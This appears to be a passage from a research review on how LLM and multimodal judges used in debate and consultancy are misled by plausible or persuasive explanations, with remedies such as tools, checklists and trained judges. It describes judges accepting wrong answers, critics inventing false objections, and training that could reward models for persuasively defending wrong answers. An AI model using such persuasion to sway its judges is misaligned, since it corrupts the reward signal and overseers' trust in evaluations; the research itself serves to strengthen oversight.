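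### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could see the decisive evidence. Fourteen models received an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, and judged whether an answer to a question about it was correct. The researchers varied only the explanation that came with the answer.

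| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification misled the judges as much as 41 persuasion techniques did on average. The more rhetorical techniques had no larger effect than the others. Generic text that didn't address the question made the judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and an explanation taken from another question made them much less willing. So the judges noticed whether the explanation supported the answer but often didn't check whether it matched the image.

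Cai and colleagues separate two effects with signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions. If R is the share of wrong answers rejected and I the share of correct answers rejected, then

d′ = z(R) − z(I) and c = ½[z(R) + z(I)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. d′ measures how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. With the averages in the table, a plain justification changes d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and c from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges were about as good at telling the answers apart as before, but they had become much easier to satisfy.

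Without an explanation, the judges accepted 77% of correct answers and 58% of wrong ones, a difference of 19 percentage points. With a plain justification the difference was 17 points, so training would still favour correct answers. But adding the justification to a wrong answer raised its acceptance rate by 13 points, about two thirds of the 19-point difference. Training could therefore also reward a model that couldn't find the right answer for explaining a wrong one well.

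The effect was smaller but did not disappear when the judges knew the answer. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly on their own. They rejected 84% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with persuasive arguments. The effect also remained when the researchers asked judges to reason before giving a verdict. But one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they came with explanations.

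Genuine evidence could also mislead the judges. In another test, they rejected 73% of wrong answers given without an explanation, 57.5% of those given with a plain explanation, and 50% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object the wrong answer named. The box correctly showed where the object was, but it didn't show that the question was about that object.

No opponent responded to any of these explanations, so this is evidence about consultancy. A critic could have pointed to the part of the image that contradicted the explanation, but a judge that doesn't look at the image might find a false criticism just as plausible as a true one.

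### How far the comparison with people goes

In the experiments on people, content outweighed cues when listeners were motivated, knew enough and had unambiguous arguments to assess.

Ability matters similarly for language models. Reasoning helped the larger Qwen3 models with difficult conversations much more than it helped the smallest one. R1 resisted false authority better in mathematics, where it could work out the answer, than in history, where it had to remember it. Brashier and colleagues' participants likewise resisted repeated falsehoods only when they knew the subject.

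Motivation has no close equivalent in models. Petty and colleagues' students had a reason to care whether the exam was a good idea, but researchers can only tell a model to be careful or let it reason for longer. A model told to look for an error can invent one. The extra reasoning that Jayarao and colleagues tested seems mostly to have made verdicts steadier, rather than making models rely more on content and less on cues, as motivation did with people.

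Clear evidence also protected the language models less than the human experiments would suggest. The images contradicted the wrong answers, and on the easy questions the judges could nearly always read them correctly. Yet an explanation made some judges accept an answer they would otherwise have rejected. One difference is that Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment misled people with a source label, while the image experiment misled judges with an argument. A judge can follow an argument carefully and still be wrong if they don't check it against the image.

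### Making judges derive the answer themselves

One remedy is to have the judge answer the question before reading any arguments. When Cai and colleagues tried this with ten judges, it raised the rejection of wrong answers by 13% compared with persuasive explanations alone. Telling judges to be conservative raised it by 25%. Results varied widely between judges, and the conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points but lowered another's by 1 point.

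Wang and colleagues tried three other prompts. Warning the judge about specific biases reduced them by up to 19%, showing it examples of unbiased judging by up to 27%, and asking it to reflect on its reasoning by up to 16%. The examples did not help consistently on factual questions.

Telling a judge to verify claims can also make it perform worse. The standard instructions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through at least one example before deciding. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 rose by 8 points in consultancy and stayed about the same in debate. The instructions seem to have led the judge to make up counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and to reject correct programs. They also made debate's advantage over consultancy look larger, at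 14.0 points with the instructions and 7.3 without them.

Removing the same instructions made the gpt-oss judge 5.5 points worse in debate. Part of that loss came from verdicts in the wrong format, which the instructions had apparently helped prevent. Developers would need to test such instructions on each judge, both with and without a critic.

This remedy is also limited, because a judge that could reliably derive the answer would not need a debate. The remedy helps most when the judge can check one disputed step, as in the tree problem, even if it couldn't have written the program.

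### Giving judges tools and criteria

A tool can check some claims more reliably than a judge can. In the story debates, a tool did this by verifying quotations. For programs, the equivalent is running the code, which would have exposed the false claim about what the circle program prints for a radius of 3, but not that 64 is the wrong answer for a radius of 10, because the judge would still need an independent way to find the right answer.

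Letting the judge run code should be especially useful against made-up objections. Critics rejected a correct answer in 3% to 11% of the programming debates, compared with less than 2% of the puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does can easily seem plausible to a judge that isn't running it, but they did not test a judge that could run the programs.

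The tools judges use to check claims can also be wrong. The researchers reviewed BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks with automatic tests, and found a problem in the instructions or tests of at least 57% of them. One task asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and last day, which makes ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. A critic could truthfully say that a correct program fails the test, and a judge that relied on the test would side with the critic. In an earlier experiment on these tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after debate, compared with 30% when they read only the answer. The researchers attribute this mostly to faulty instructions and tests, which had caused reasonable programs to be marked as wrong.

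Written criteria can also help judges. Jayarao and colleagues gave their largest judge a detailed checklist for safety questions, which raised its accuracy from 84% to 95% without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning without the checklist raised it to only 88%. Such a checklist works when developers can say in advance what a good answer looks like. It would be harder to write one for a research plan, and a debater could learn to meet the listed criteria without giving a good answer.

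### Training the judge

Developers can also train the judge instead of instructing it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* reports that among judges that output only a score, those trained on larger and better-curated sets of human preferences were much harder to sway. The paper compared existing judges, so other differences between them may have contributed. The NYU experiments give more direct evidence. After fine-tuning, their GPT-4 Turbo judge stopped favouring the consultant and was no longer swayed by two known tricks.

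Both kinds of training teach a judge to resist cues that appear in its training data. A debater that is still learning may find cues that don't, so developers would have to keep collecting its newest arguments and labelling them correctly. This is feasible for code with good tests, but much harder for tasks where nobody knows the correct answer.

Elasky and colleagues suggest a check that needs only a small set of questions with known answers. Before using debate to assign rewards, developers would measure whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge uses that advantage. They would have to repeat the check during training because the critic would change. They should also include cases in which the critic is wrong, because a judge that merely copies a good critic would otherwise pass.
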